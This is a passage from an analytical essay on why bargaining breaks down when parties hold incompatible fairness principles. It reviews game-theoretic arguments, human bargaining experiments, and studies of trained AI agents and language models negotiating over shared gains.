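| They follow a fixed rule | Yes | Only by creating a gap, since any gap is enough | Yes | Yes |
| They want to deter exploitation | Yes, if it sets their minimums | Only by creating a gap, if the minimums are rigid | Yes, unless they can keep a compromise secret | Yes |
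| They expect the other to yield | Partly, since people without principles can make the same gamble | Yes | No, if each learns that the other will not yield | Usually, by giving them the same expectation |

To see the effect of asymmetry, suppose A contributes 300 and B contributes 200. Proportional and equal division are then 200 apart instead of 600. Partners who want fairness would both refuse to accept the other's division in full only if the weight they put on fairness exceeded 35, compared with 3.3 before. No compromise would be acceptable to both only if that weight exceeded about 150, compared with 16.5. Even the highest estimate of the average person's weight, 7.7, is far below 35.

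Partners who care only about money also have less reason to hold out. To do so, A would have to be 78% sure that B would yield, up from 50%, and B would have to be 75% sure that A would, up from 33%. For agents with rigid minimums, however, a gap of 200 prevents a deal just as a gap of 600 does.

A clash of principles can persist despite disclosure and contracts, which distinguishes it from private information and commitment problems. But the Center on Long-Term Risk says that disclosure and commitment alone also cannot solve miscoordination or conflict-prone preferences, the other two entries in the 2022 taxonomy. The persistence of the clash therefore shows that Fearon's list is incomplete, but not that the 2022 list is.

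A better reason for a separate entry is that the remedies for the other causes may not work here. For miscoordination, the Center suggests conditional commitments and bargaining protocols, and for conflict-prone preferences, it suggests training environments that do not favour traits such as spite. An agent that insists on equal division may have no spite to remove, and a protocol for exchanging offers does not help if the agent rejects every offer its partner is willing to make.

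Stastny and colleagues argue that agents should also treat normative disagreement differently from cheating. Punishment can deter a cheater by making cheating unprofitable, but an agent that follows a different principle already gains nothing from the breakdown, so punishing it may only add to the loss. A shared principle, or a willingness to follow more than one, addresses the disagreement itself.

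Incompatible fairness norms have a distinctive remedy, which makes them a useful category but does not prove that they are as basic a cause as the others. A mediator can sometimes resolve a dispute over private information, but we would not say that the lack of a mediator caused the dispute. The case for a separate cause is strongest for agents that hold strictly to their principles, because their breakdowns have all the features in the table except a gradual response to asymmetry. It is weakest for agents that are only hoping the other will yield, because agents without any principles can break down in the same way.

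### Whether principles only disguise self-interest

In every clash of principles over the joint project, each partner's principle favours that partner. A sceptic may suspect that A believes in proportional division because A contributed more, and that B's belief in equal division is just as convenient, but the pattern would be the same if everyone were sincere. If A believes in equal division and B in proportional division, their demands total only 1,400 and the deal succeeds. Breakdowns therefore show only the disagreements in which each partner's principle favours that partner.

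Disguised self-interest also cannot easily explain a final refusal. If A only wants money, A will drop the principle and take 1,000 once it is clear that B will not move. The pretence can delay a deal while B is unsure about A's motives, or while A hopes that B will yield, but private information or miscoordination causes those delays. Reversing the roles is a better test of sincerity, because a sincere believer in proportional division would accept 400 as the small contributor.

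Self-interest has even less to do with some failures to settle on a joint action. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the players fail to coordinate even when each follows the principle that favours the other player.

Experiments on self-serving judgements of fairness suggest that self-interest may still influence which principles people come to believe. But people can sincerely hold a belief that has a selfish origin, and someone who does can turn down 1,000. Elster's advice that the parties stop appealing to norms assumes this sincerity, because stopping would not make agreement any easier if norms were only a disguise for self-interest.

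### Whether reasonable agents would converge

Another objection is that sufficiently reasonable agents would discuss their principles and settle on one. Torges takes this possibility seriously and imagines advanced systems trying to work out the correct axioms for bargaining, or at least ones they can both accept. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to hold such discussions.

Torges replies that nothing guarantees that training will favour this kind of reasoning, and that a system's preference for one principle may already be fixed by the time it meets another system. More fundamentally, any choice of principle favours one side, so choosing a principle is itself a bargaining problem. If the agents need another principle to solve that problem, they can disagree about it too, which Torges describes as incompatibility problems "all the way down".

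The regress is an obstacle, but disagreement can shrink at each step. Suppose A and B care only about their average payoffs and agree to choose between their two divisions by lottery. A thinks influence should be proportional to contributions, so A wants an 80% chance of proportional division. B thinks influence should be equal, so B wants a 50% chance. They could hold another lottery to decide which of these lotteries to use.

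| What they have to settle | A's average payoff under A's proposal | A's average payoff under B's proposal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The division | 1,600 | 1,000 | 600 |
| The odds for each division | 1,480 | 1,300 | 180 |
| The odds for each lottery | 1,444 | 1,390 | 54 |

Each step reduces the gap by 70%, and the proposals approach about 1,429 for A and 571 for B. Partners with an ordinary concern for fairness could easily overlook a gap of 54. But if A insists that any fair procedure must end in a payment of 1,600, the gap never shrinks. Reasoning together helps only agents who are willing to give the other side's principle some chance of winning.

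It is also unclear whether there is one correct principle for the parties to find. Hammond and colleagues note that people disagree about whether one can always identify the right equilibrium.

### Where later taxonomies put it

Hammond and colleagues, including Clifton, sort failures by what the agents want. Miscoordination is a failure among agents with the same goal, conflict is a failure among agents with different goals, and collusion is cooperation that other people do not want. A and B want different divisions, so their clash of principles counts as conflict rather than miscoordination.

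Their main examples of conflict, however, are social dilemmas, military uses of AI, and coercion. They call incompatible solutions "one possible cause of conflict" when discussing research on how to choose among equilibria, and cite Stastny and colleagues. They cite the same paper when discussing conventions among agents with a common goal and when warning about negotiators trained with too narrow a range of partners. They treat bargaining itself mainly as an information problem, in which agents make incompatible demands because they do not know what others will accept.

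They also define conflict as any outcome that is not Pareto-optimal when agents have partly opposed goals. So whether a breakdown between A and B is a conflict depends on what we count as their goals. If A and B want fairness so strongly that every deal is worse than a breakdown for at least one of them, the breakdown is Pareto-optimal by their own standards, and the definition, taken literally, would not count it as conflict.

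Several publications from 2026 use similar categories. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) defines conflict as agents with divergent interests failing to reach mutually acceptable outcomes, which is broad enough to include a clash of principles. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "miscoordination" for problems between cooperating agents, such as misread messages and faulty handoffs, so the term would exclude such a clash.

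*Institutional AI* (2026) adopts the three categories of Hammond and colleagues and links them to remedies. It treats miscoordination as a technical problem that shared standards can reduce, and conflict as a result of agents pursuing actions with high utility for them. A clash of principles fits neither description well, because a shared message format would not reconcile demands for 1,600 and 1,000, and a breakdown need not benefit either agent.

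*GT-HarmBench* (2026) instead classifies risks by the structure of games in which two players each have two options. This approach can identify a game with two good outcomes that the players rank in opposite order, but the payoffs do not show which principles the players use. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, two utilitarians meet at the Bach concert, while a utilitarian and an egalitarian with the same payoffs end up at different concerts.

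*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to giving the failure its own entry. It lists "non-convergence without an arbitrator", in which agents with different constraints remain deadlocked and a moderator who only summarises their positions cannot help. It classes this as a governance failure because the system has no way to pause, arbitrate or change its plan. The category could therefore cover a deadlock over delivery dates as well as one over fair shares.

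## What experiments with people show

Experimenters create situations in which several fairness principles are plausible and compare them with situations in which the principles all recommend the same division. They use this method because they can't assign sincere beliefs about fairness to people at random and count how many pairs fail to agree, which would be the ideal experiment.

### Two kinds of equality

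In experiments published in 1979 and 1981, the economist Alvin Roth and colleagues had pairs of people bargain over lottery tickets instead of money. *The pernicious role of asymmetric history in negotiations* (Dezső, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) reports that each player's share of the tickets was their chance of winning a prize, and that the two players' prizes could differ.

Suppose one player can win $20 and the other $5. If they divide the tickets equally, each has a 50% chance of winning, worth $10 on average to one and $2.50 to the other. To equalise their average winnings at $4, they must give the $20 player only 20% of the tickets. Players who know only their own prize cannot work out this second division. When Roth's players knew both prizes, those with the smaller prize argued in their messages that they should get more than half of the tickets to make up for it.

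Telling the players more gave them another principle to argue about. It should have helped if private information were the only obstacle to a deal. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, each player gets 50% whatever the prizes are, so a player who asks for compensation is in effect rejecting scale invariance.

Dezső and colleagues also describe experiments from 1990 in which pairs divided a sum that shrank every time someone rejected an offer. Pairs settled less often when the money shrank faster for one partner than for the other. That could be because they disagreed about what was fair. But unequal shrinkage also weakens one side's bargaining position, and the partners may have disagreed about how much that should matter.

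### Unequal contributions and slow agreement

Birkeland (2010), in *Negotiation under possible third party settlement*, had 56 Norwegian business students type text for ten minutes. Each earned either 0.75 or 1.50 kroner per correct word, a rate set at random after the typing ended. Pairs then pooled their earnings and took turns proposing how to divide them. Every rejection reduced the money by 4%, and they could continue until nothing was left. Each student negotiated four times with changing partners, for a total of 112 negotiations.

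Birkeland and Tungodden later divided these negotiations into two groups. In 15 of them, the partners had typed the same amount at the same price, so every plausible principle gave them half each. All 15 ended in an equal split, and only one lasted more than five rounds. In the other 97, the partners differed in the amount typed or the price. Of these, 51% ended in an unequal split and 22 lasted more than five rounds, by which time at least 18% of the money was gone.

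All 112 negotiations ended in a deal, at an average cost of 8% of the money, so the experiment is evidence of delay, not breakdown. Even that evidence is weak, because with only 15 negotiations between equals, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. That calculation also doesn't account for the same students taking part in several negotiations.

In a questionnaire afterwards, 57% of the students said the division should depend on the number of words typed, 39% said each partner should keep what they had earned, and 4% preferred equal division. Yet almost half of the 97 unequal negotiations ended in an equal split. Students who disagreed about whether a lucky price should count may have accepted half each as a compromise that neither thought ideal. But Rubinstein's model also predicts nearly equal shares under these rules for players who care only about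 money, so the equal splits are weak evidence about motives.

In a second version of Birkeland's experiment, another 48 students bargained under the same rules, except that either partner could ask another student to impose a division, at a cost of 5% to each. They did this in only 15 of 96 negotiations, but the average loss fell from 8% to 3%. Partners rejected 19% of first offers, down from 45%, and first offers followed the amounts typed much more closely. The option was assigned at random, so students' principles probably varied as much in this group as in the other. Much of the original delay therefore seems to have come from opening offers that students would not have wanted to defend before a neutral judge.

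Another of Birkeland's results supports this. Before negotiating, the students had divided money with partners who had no say. About a third gave less than even the most self-serving of the three principles allowed, and the negotiations these students opened tended to cost more. Greed can therefore cause delays that seem to result from a clash of principles.

Gächter and Riedl (2003) measured disagreement about fairness directly in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*. In Vienna, 45 pairs of students played department heads in a firm with a salary budget of 2,490 points. Whoever did better in a knowledge quiz had a claim to 1,660 points, and the other to 830. For all but one pair, the budget then fell to 2,050, 440 too little to meet both claims. The partners had 15 minutes to agree on a new division by exchanging offers and messages, and got nothing if they failed.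 Quiz winners could use their larger claim as an argument but had no other advantage in the bargaining.

Before they started, each student privately wrote down what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. The most common answer was to keep the old proportions, two thirds for the winner and one third for the loser. In 23 of the 45 pairs, the winner named a larger fair share for the winner than the loser did. When these pairs reached a deal, they took 737 seconds on average, compared with 435 for the others. Partners whose judgements were further apart made smaller and later concessions.

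This links delay to disagreement about fairness more closely than Birkeland's comparison does. But stubbornness could explain some of the link, since a stubborn person may both consider a large share fair and concede slowly. Delay also cost nothing until the deadline. Some pairs failed to agree at all, but Gächter and Riedl could only indirectly connect these failures to the fairness judgements.

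### Refused offers and failed deals

Winter, Rauhut and Helbing (2012), in *How Norms Can Generate Conflict*, compared how often bargaining failed between people with the same fairness principle and between people with different ones. They gave 92 students in Leipzig a text about the Palace of Westminster to read at home, then paid them one euro for each correct answer to 20 questions about it. Partners pooled their earnings and divided them by playing the ultimatum game.

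Each student stated an offer, and the lowest offer they would accept, for every amount the partner might have contributed. Winter and colleagues classed students as believers in equal division if their answers stayed near half regardless of the contributions, and as believers in proportional division if their answers rose with the contributions. They then used the answers of 70 students with clear principles to work out the outcome of all 4,830 possible pairings. The table shows how often the responder would refuse the offer.

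| | Responder believes in equal division | Responder believes in proportional division |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer believes in equal division** | 31% | 44% |
| **Proposer believes in proportional division** | 35% | 35% |

Overall, 39% of offers failed when the principles differed and 32% when they were the same, so most of the failures would have happened even if the principles had matched. Two people who both believe in equal division can still fail to agree if one offers 45% and the other insists on 50%.

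The whole difference comes from proposers who believed in equal division, since the responder's agreement made no difference to those who believed in proportional division. Winter and colleagues acknowledge that this result challenges their theory, and suggest that it may have arisen because the questions were hypothetical.

The gap of seven percentage points probably understates the effect of incompatible demands, because many pairs with different principles had compatible demands. In a separate calculation covering all the students, the failure rate rose from about 25% when the partners had contributed similar amounts to about 55% when one had contributed almost everything. We would expect this rise if principles were responsible for the failures.

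However, the proposers did not know what the responders would accept. Some would presumably have offered more if they had known, so private information may have caused some of these failures.

Pham and colleagues removed part of this uncertainty. Their 114 students each chose a division rule before they knew whether they would be the larger or smaller contributor: 40% chose equal gain, 35% proportional division and 25% equal division. They then spent a few minutes positioning sliders, and the better performer in each pair received the larger contribution to invest. The students played eight rounds with changing partners. Partners who had chosen different rules learned each other's choice and then bargained. Partners who had chosen the same rule bargained only if at least one of them rejected the division it gave.

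The students bargained under one of three procedures. The table shows how much of the total they received on average.

| Procedure | All pairs | Pairs that bargained |
|---|---|---|
| One simultaneous demand each, without messages | 77% | 72% |
| One minute of messages, then one demand each | 91% | 89% |
| Three minutes of messages and offers | 95% | 95% |

These are not success rates, because partners who failed to agree still kept their contributions, which averaged very roughly half of the total. If failed deals caused all of the losses, about half of the pairs failed to agree when they could not communicate, a fifth when they could exchange messages first, and a tenth in open bargaining. The real failure rates were probably lower in the two demand games, where partners could also lose money by asking for too little.

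Pham and colleagues do not report failures separately for pairs that had chosen different rules. Their plan, the AEA RCT Registry's *When norms are broken* (2023), listed the divisions such pairs would reach among the main outcomes, but the published results combine them with pairs that had the same rule and rejected it. Judging by the number of pairings, about three quarters of the bargaining pairs had chosen different rules. The figures therefore mostly describe people who disagreed, but we cannot tell what effect the disagreement itself had. The data are public, so someone could still work this out.

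The students often compromised. Equal gain, which lies between the other two rules, was the most common result regardless of which rule people had chosen at the start. It was the closest rule for 46% of the demands in the two demand games and 52% of the agreements in open bargaining. This fits the earlier calculation that partners with a moderate concern for fairness can get stuck when each makes a single demand, but have room to compromise if they can adjust.

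Dezső and colleagues caused a large increase in failed deals by changing what had happened between the partners beforehand. They had 196 pairs of people in Budapest, nearly all of them students, answer trivia questions for money. Some pairs split their first earnings equally, while in others the better scorer took everything. The partners then answered new questions and bargained over the new earnings. Each made a demand without seeing the other's, and if the demands were incompatible, they tried once more. If they failed again, they lost 20% of the money and the rest was divided at random.

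| What happened in the first stage | Pairs that failed to agree in the second |
|---|---|
| The partners split the money equally | 7.7% |
| One partner took everything from the other | 27.7% |
| Each had won or lost everything with somebody else | 8.6% |

People who had previously lost everything seldom failed to reach a deal unless they faced the person who had benefited from their loss. In those pairs, when the first attempt at a deal failed, losers next asked for 55% of the money on average and winners for 47%, which together exceeded the total by only two percentage points. But 41% of the losers repeated their first demand exactly, compared with 14% of the winners.

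Dezső and colleagues suspect that the losers considered compensation fair and the winners considered the past irrelevant. They could not confirm this because the partners exchanged no messages. Losers may also have resented the person who got their money, even though the rules, not the winner, had decided the first division.

### Sincere principles and convenient ones

To find out whether people believe in a principle or only find it convenient, experimenters can reverse the roles, as suggested earlier.

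Winter and colleagues had every student answer for every possible contribution by the partner, so they could identify anyone who wanted proportional division after contributing more and equal division after contributing less. Only three of the 92 students showed this pattern as proposers, and only three did as responders.

Pham and colleagues found much less consistency. Their students chose a rule without knowing which position they would be in, then decided whether to accept what it gave them. The table shows how many rejected their own rule when their partner had chosen it too.

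| Student's own contribution | Equal division | Equal gain | Proportional division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 33.3% | 89.5% |
| 200 | 0% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
| 300 | 0% | 21.9% | 35.3% |
| 400 | 7.1% | 27.6% | 5% |
| 500 | 35.7% | 24.0% | 0% |
| 600 | 66.7% | 28.1% | 0% |

In the 65 pairs that shared proportional division, the smaller contributor rejected it 42 times and the larger contributor once. With equal division, only larger contributors rejected it. Overall, 74% of the students accepted the result of their own rule, but many of them had no reason to object to it.

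A student who rejected the rule may still have chosen it sincerely. Someone might like proportional division in general but find it too harsh to get one seventh of the money after contributing 100 to a partner's 600. Students may also have accepted a rule they didn't sincerely favor, to avoid the risk of bargaining. They rejected their own rule 20% of the time when this meant making a single demand without messages, and 35% of the time when it meant open bargaining.

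The method may explain why the students in Leipzig were so much more consistent than those in Japan. They answered for all the contributions in one sitting, so an inconsistency would have been easy to notice, and most of their answers concerned situations that would never arise. The students in Japan chose a rule before they knew what it would cost them with a particular partner. Most people seem able to apply a principle consistently when asked, but many give it up when it becomes expensive.

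Giving up a principle can make a clash either more or less likely. A smaller contributor who follows proportional division makes a demand compatible with almost any other, so dropping that principle for a larger demand makes a clash more likely. But people who rejected their own rule often chose a middle position. In the demand games, 69% of those who had shared equal division and 53% of those who had shared proportional division made demands closest to equal gain. If both partners do this, their demands are compatible.

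Self-interest can also affect what people sincerely believe. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had people negotiate the settlement of a lawsuit. Some learned which side they were on before reading the case, and others only afterwards. Those who knew their side while reading reached a settlement less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results.

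Everyone in the original experiment knew which side they were on by the time they bargained, so they all had the same reason to make convenient arguments. But some had formed their view of the case before they had a stake in it. If people were only pretending to think their demands were fair, this timing should not have mattered. It did matter, which suggests that people interpret the evidence in their own favour and then believe their conclusions.

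People can disagree about a fair outcome even when they hold the same principle. Two people can agree that a defendant should pay for the harm done and still disagree about how much harm there was. Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, found a similar problem when partners bargained over joint earnings. They used easy and hard tasks to change people's confidence in their own relative performance, and bargaining failed more than three times as often after the easy task as after the hard one. If two partners both believe in proportional division and each thinks they did 60% of the work, their demands add up to 120% of the earnings. Because they share a principle, an accurate record of the work could settle the dispute.

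Birkeland and Pham and colleagues avoided this problem by telling partners exactly what each had contributed. In the Vienna experiment, the quiz result was also clear, and self-serving bias was small. Winners thought on average that they should get 64.0% of the money, and losers thought the winners should get 61.6%. The losers therefore said they deserved less than 40%, which is hard to explain as a bargaining tactic, particularly since their partners never saw the answer.

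A better test of sincerity would record people's principles before they knew their positions, tell them all the facts, and see whether they refused real offers both when the principle favoured them and when it did not. Pham and colleagues came close to this design, but they analysed who abandoned a rule rather than who rejected a final offer because of one.

### How often a clash ends in no deal

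When people can communicate and revise their offers, they usually reach a deal even if their principles differ. The difference mainly leads to delay, or to a division that at least one of them considers less than fair. Failure is common when each side has only one or two chances to make a demand. The procedure made a bigger difference in these experiments than the principles did. In Japan, open bargaining raised the share of the money that pairs received by 23 percentage points, while in Leipzig, sharing a principle reduced refusals by only seven. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that most people are flexible rather than strict partners, in the sense used earlier.

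That conclusion applies to students bargaining over small sums. Participants received the equivalent of about $21 on average in Japan, €12.50 in Vienna and $48 in Norway. Small stakes could make insistence look more common than it is, because people who insist on a principle risk little when there is only €10 to lose. Pham and colleagues expect that fewer people would risk bargaining if the sum were very large. But small stakes could also have the opposite effect, since few people have strong convictions about how to divide money earned in a slider task.

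Experimenters often use a quiz or a typing task to make people feel they have earned something, but this may not work reliably. An influential 1994 experiment found that proposers in the ultimatum game offer less if they have earned the role. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* reports three attempts to reproduce this result, with more than 1,250 participants, and all three failed. Earning a role is different from contributing money, and the participants in Vienna clearly cared about their quiz results. Still, if some participants felt no real claim to a larger share, the experiments would underestimate how firmly people defend claims they have spent years building.

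The students were also mostly anonymous to each other and had nobody to answer to, so a student who gave in could collect the money and leave. A union leader who accepts an unfair contract may lose the next election, and the employer will remember the concession.

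## What AI agents do when their principles differ

Researchers can randomly assign sincere principles to AI agents, though not to people, because whoever trains an agent can choose what it aims for. Stastny and colleagues did this in 2021 with small, purpose-built agents. Researchers have since watched language models negotiate many thousands of times, but they have nearly always told the agents to do as well as possible for themselves.

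### Where an agent's principles come from

An AI agent gets a fairness principle most directly from an explicit objective. A company that wants its negotiating agent to be fair has to decide what counts as fair. It might train the agent to maximise the total payoff, while a competitor trains its own to help whoever gains least.

An agent's training partners can have a similar effect without anyone choosing a principle. Agents that learn by bargaining with each other only need to settle on some division of the gains, and separate groups may settle on different ones. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports such differences among nine language models that negotiated supply contracts. When both sides used the same model, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. These differences may reflect habits rather than principles,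 and many aspects of training could have caused them.

Users can also pass on their views through their instructions. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental marketplace in which Imas and colleagues had people write prompts for agents that bargained for them. The results varied more than when people bargained directly. Users may not mind if their agents insist on fairness. According to *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people consider it no less appropriate for a language model to refuse an unfair offer on someone's behalf than for a person to refuse it.

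Finally, language models learn from human writing, in which people defend many different principles. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested which of these principles four models from 2024 would apply. They asked each model 100 times per problem for the fairest way to share a few indivisible goods, and compared the answers with people's. In one illustration, three goods are worth 45, 20 and 35 to the first person and 35, 40 and 25 to the second.

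| Principle | First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value | Third good | First good | 35, 35 |
| Nobody prefers the other's share | First good | Second good | 45, 40 |
| Best for the worse-off person | First good | Second and third goods | 45, 65 |
| Largest total | First and third goods | Second good | 80, 40 |

People often chose the division that came closest to equal value. The models rarely did so unless it also left nobody preferring the other's share. But when Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of divisions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the equal one. The models may have had trouble working out an equal division on their own, so their first answers may not reflect what they considered fair.

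All four models also changed their answers when they would receive some of the goods themselves, while people's answers did not change significantly. The models were not bargaining, so the study does not show whether any of them would reject a deal on principle. The models are also several generations old. A more recent comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), includes the ultimatum and dictator games and finds that models from different providers still differ in how they cooperate.

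### The first direct test

Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents in four games. Two have a single obvious way to cooperate, and the other two are bargaining problems in which principles can conflict.

| Game | What the agents do | Can an agent gain by cheating? | Can principles conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Choose whether to cooperate | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Collect coins on a grid; any coin earns 1, but taking one of the other's colour costs the other 2 | Yes | No |
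| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Choose a concert | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Collect some coins together and others alone | Yes | Yes |

In the last game, two coins appear at a time. The agents can collect a "Cooperation coin" only by moving onto it together, while only the agent of the matching colour can collect a "Disagreement coin". The total payoff is highest if they always take the Cooperation coin, but one agent gains more from this than the other. Under a principle that also includes equality, the agent that gains less can therefore sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

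The agents learned by one of two methods. In the first, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each agent tries to increase its own reward, without being given a welfare function, and takes into account how its behaviour will affect what the other agent learns.

The second method, a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), starts from a welfare function. The agent learns the joint behaviour that maximises this function and, separately, how to punish a partner. It cooperates until it detects cheating, punishes for a while, and then cooperates again. Some of these agents had a utilitarian welfare function. Others had an inequality-averse one, which takes the total payoff and subtracts a penalty for the gap between the two agents' recent earnings:

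*V*<sub>1</sub> + *V*<sub>2</sub> − *β* × (average of |*e*<sub>1</sub> − *e*<sub>2</sub>|)

Here *V* is an agent's total payoff, *e* is its recent earnings, and *β* sets the size of the penalty.

Stastny and colleagues compared self-play, in which agents meet the partners they trained with, to cross-play, in which they meet agents from a separate training run. Cross-play partners had either the same welfare function or different ones. Each agent fully knew the other's rewards, so private information about payoffs cannot explain the bargaining failures.

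To avoid favouring one principle, they scored each result by whichever welfare function *w* rated it higher:

score = largest value of (*w*(result) − *w*(failure)) / (*w*(best possible) − *w*(failure))

In Bach or Stravinsky, always meeting at Bach scores 1 because it is the best utilitarian result. Always meeting at Stravinsky also scores 1 because it is the best inequality-averse result, even though it scores only 0.8 by the utilitarian function. Always going to different concerts scores 0. A low score therefore means the agents did poorly by both principles.

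In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents from separate training runs typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse than in self-play when they had the same welfare function, and much worse when they had different ones. The table gives the cross-play scores of the amTFT agents in the asymmetric Coin Game. Agents marked "either" could use both principles.

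| | Second agent: utilitarian | Second agent: inequality-averse | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First agent: inequality-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First agent: either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Pairs of separately trained agents with the same principle scored 0.82 or 0.95, so separate training did little harm by itself. A utilitarian first agent and an inequality-averse second agent scored only 0.12, but they scored 0.92 when they swapped principles.

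This resembles the joint project, where principles clash only if each favours the agent that holds it. Each principle would also favour its holder here if the first agent gains more from Cooperation coins, because the utilitarian principle would then favour the first agent and the inequality-averse principle the second.

The LOLA agents show that such differences can arise by accident. In Bach or Stravinsky, some pairs learned to meet at one concert and some at the other, although nobody had given them a principle. Agents from different pairs then often failed to meet when matched with each other.

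The LOLA results for the asymmetric Coin Game are less informative. Nearly all the agents learned to divide the rewards fairly equally, so Stastny and colleagues labelled the ones slightly closer to the utilitarian result "utilitarian". Because the difference was so small, agents with different labels did little worse together than agents with the same label. The researchers also discarded some training runs, including utilitarian ones that had learned the egalitarian result in Bach or Stravinsky. This made the contrast between principles clearer, but the results therefore do not show how reliably training instils a principle.

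### Punishing a partner for being fair

In the asymmetric Coin Game, some agents treated their partner's principled behaviour as cheating. An amTFT agent checks for cheating by comparing what its partner earned with what the partner would have earned by cooperating, but it defines cooperation by its own welfare function.

Suppose a utilitarian agent expects both agents to go to the Cooperation coin. Its inequality-averse partner takes a Disagreement coin instead, because the partner's principle allows a disadvantaged agent to catch up. The utilitarian agent thinks its partner has earned more than it should have, so it punishes the partner by trying to minimize the partner's reward. If the punishment works perfectly, neither agent collects anything.

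This may also explain why the reverse combination did well. An inequality-averse agent expects its disadvantaged partner to take a Disagreement coin occasionally. A utilitarian partner doesn't take that coin, so it earns less than its share and gives the first agent no reason to punish it.

In Bach or Stravinsky, where players have no incentive to cheat, the agents did not mistake disagreement for cheating. But they also had no way to respond to disagreement, so they kept failing to coordinate.

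Stastny and colleagues also proved that agents can be ideal partners for their own kind and still do very badly with others. One example is an agent that follows its principle until its partner departs from that principle once, and then punishes the partner forever. Two such agents never need to punish each other if they share a principle, but if their principles differ, each soon sees a departure and both start punishing. From then on, neither gets more than it could have secured against an opponent whose only aim was to hurt it.

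In Bach or Stravinsky, the first player can do the most harm to the second by always choosing Bach, and the second can do the most harm to the first by always choosing Stravinsky. A utilitarian first player and an egalitarian second player would make the same choices by following their principles, so neither could tell from those choices whether the other was following a principle or punishing it.

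### Agents that accept several principles

Stastny and colleagues then gave amTFT agents a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of just one. These agents work as follows.

1. The agent starts with one welfare function from its set.
2. If its partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent picks again from the set at random.
3. If the partner is cheating rather than following another principle, the agent punishes it as before.

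In Bach or Stravinsky, these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no welfare function in common. If both agents accept both principles and pick again after every mismatch, they have a 50% chance of matching each time, so on average they mismatch once before they match. If both accept the same three principles, they mismatch twice on average. Stastny and colleagues suggest that an agent that accepts many principles should favour the ones its partner is most likely to hold.

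Only one of the two agents needed to be flexible. In the asymmetric Coin Game, a utilitarian first agent scored 0.69 with a partner that accepted either principle, but 0.12 with one that accepted only the inequality-averse principle. Agents that shared no principle did not always fail in this game, since one such case scored 0.92.

The experiments show that bargaining can break down because agents' principles differ, even when the agents know each other's rewards and do well with partners that share their principles. But these were two-player games with simple rules, and the agents could not discuss their disagreement. The designers chose the two welfare functions and wrote the rule for switching between them. An agent with only one principle kept to it because it was programmed with no alternative, so the results do not show whether a more capable system would be equally rigid.

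### How readily language models agree

Language models can explain their demands, revise them and respond to arguments, and they usually reach a deal. Liang and Xu's agents reached one in 98.9% of negotiations. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models against a simulated negotiator. The leading models almost always closed a deal when one was possible, though some got much better terms than others. Older models failed more often. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports average deal rates of about 70% to 89% for models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5.

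Agents can agree often and still lose much of the possible gains. Liang and Xu's agents took about three rounds to agree where theory predicted 1.25, and they lost 21% to 34% of the possible gains to the delay. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that agents often agreed on contracts that left joint gains unclaimed, and the best model scored only 42.3 out of 100. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents asked for equal amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and almost half of these rounds had wasteful results because the agents needed different amounts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for equal amounts more often than GPT-5 Mini did.

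The models also agree to very unequal deals. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the same model bargained over the price of an item. In one version, both agents knew the seller's cost and the buyer's valuation. In another, they knew only that a profitable price existed. With four messages, full information raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3% but also made its deals far more lopsided.

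The imbalance was greatest when one agent made a single offer and the other could only accept or reject it. With full information, GPT-5.1 sellers got an average of 97.3% of the gains in deals where they made the offer and 0.4% in deals where they received it. People in the ultimatum game often refuse such unequal offers. These agents behaved much more like the purely self-interested players in bargaining theory.

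Most models reached more equal deals when they had more time to negotiate. On a scale where an equal split scores 1, Claude Opus 5.5's deals under full information scored 0.24 with two messages and 0.92 with six. Grok 4.7 remained an exception, as its sellers still got 98.7% of the gains when they opened the bargaining and 17.4% when they did not.

Agents sometimes accept bad offers by mistake, which does not show that they are willing to compromise. The weakest models in Liang and Xu's study accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, while the strongest never did. Erdogan and colleagues found 13 cases in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing price, and in 11 of them it had recommended refusing in its written reasoning.

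Language models can also be more accommodating than people. Qian and colleagues compared 216 people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in a game of trading coloured chips. People proposed trades that followed fairness norms more closely, but other people often refused them. The models proposed more generous trades, which other models usually accepted. In one version of the game, the models captured 62% of the possible gains, compared with 59% for people.

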